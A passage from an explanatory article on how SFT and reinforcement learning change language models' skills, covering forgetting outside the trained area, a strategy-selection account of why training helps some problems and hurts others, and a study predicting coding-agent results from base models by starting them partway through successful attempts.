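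SFT on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model caused more forgetting. Gemma got worse in every area tested outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse on many tasks, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. It scored higher than both Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The researchers explain the pattern by treating a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems and suppresses the rest. Among the strategies that work, those the model used more often before training remain more common.

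Suppose a model facing a new problem would choose strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% before training, and that training favours A and B. C then disappears, while A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. The model's success rate increases from 50% to 62.5% if only A solves the problem, but falls from 20% to zero if only C does. The same training run therefore helps with one problem and causes forgetting on another. SFT is riskier in this account because it strengthens only the strategies in the examples, even when others would also have worked.

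This theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether training creates new ones. To test that separately, the researchers compared 16 responses from Qwen before training with 16 after training for each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the earlier 16. Many of those strategies may have been rare before training rather than new, since a strategy that the model uses in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

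Results with 1,024 attempts were just as mixed, so a result on one benchmark is evidently a poor guide to the same training's effect on another. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained models solved fewer problems than the originals. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen rarely solved and had not been trained on, mathematics training raised its single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Two models, one trained only on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code, were also tested on a set of programming contests, where one improved at 1,024 attempts and the other got worse.

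### Predicting the result from the base model

Before paying for post-training, a developer would like to know which base model will benefit most. Letting each model attempt the final task many times doesn't show this for coding agents, because a base model usually can't operate the harness. It scores close to zero even when it could write the necessary code.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, get round this by starting the base model partway through a successful attempt. They take an attempt by a strong post-trained model such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, replay it, and run the task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass marks what they call the decisive step. They give the base model everything up to that point and then measure three things:

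- How much probability it assigns to the successful edit, in bits per byte. Lower is better.
- Whether it can pick the successful edit from four options, when the other three fail the tests.
- How often at least one of several continuations it writes passes the tests.

The researchers applied the measures to ten base models and compared the results with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. When the measures used attempts taken from DeepSWE, the rank correlations were 0.96 for the probability of the edit, 0.87 for the multiple-choice test and 0.95 for written continuations, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly. HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, had a correlation of −0.39, so it was no use for choosing a base model.

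Several developers had produced the ten post-trained models, using different methods. To remove that difference, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on the same data for 1,000 steps.

| Base model | Bits per byte | Multiple choice | At least one success in 32 continuations | SWE-bench Verified after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 53.1% |
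| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% |

All three measures ranked the models correctly. But with only three models, any one measure had a one in six chance of doing so by luck. Agreement was also weaker for some measures when the starting attempts came from other benchmarks. The multiple-choice scores are close together and not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the written continuations separate the models much more clearly.

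Identical fine-tuning left a gap of 33 points between the best and worst models, which suggests that much of what decides a coding agent's final score is in place before agent training begins. The results can't show how much post-training adds to any one model, because the models could keep the same order whether training added 5 points to each or 50. The continuations are also an incomplete test of ability, because a stronger model has already explored the code and done all the work up to the decisive step. A base model that can finish the repair may still be unable to find the fault, and post-training would have to supply or draw out that ability.
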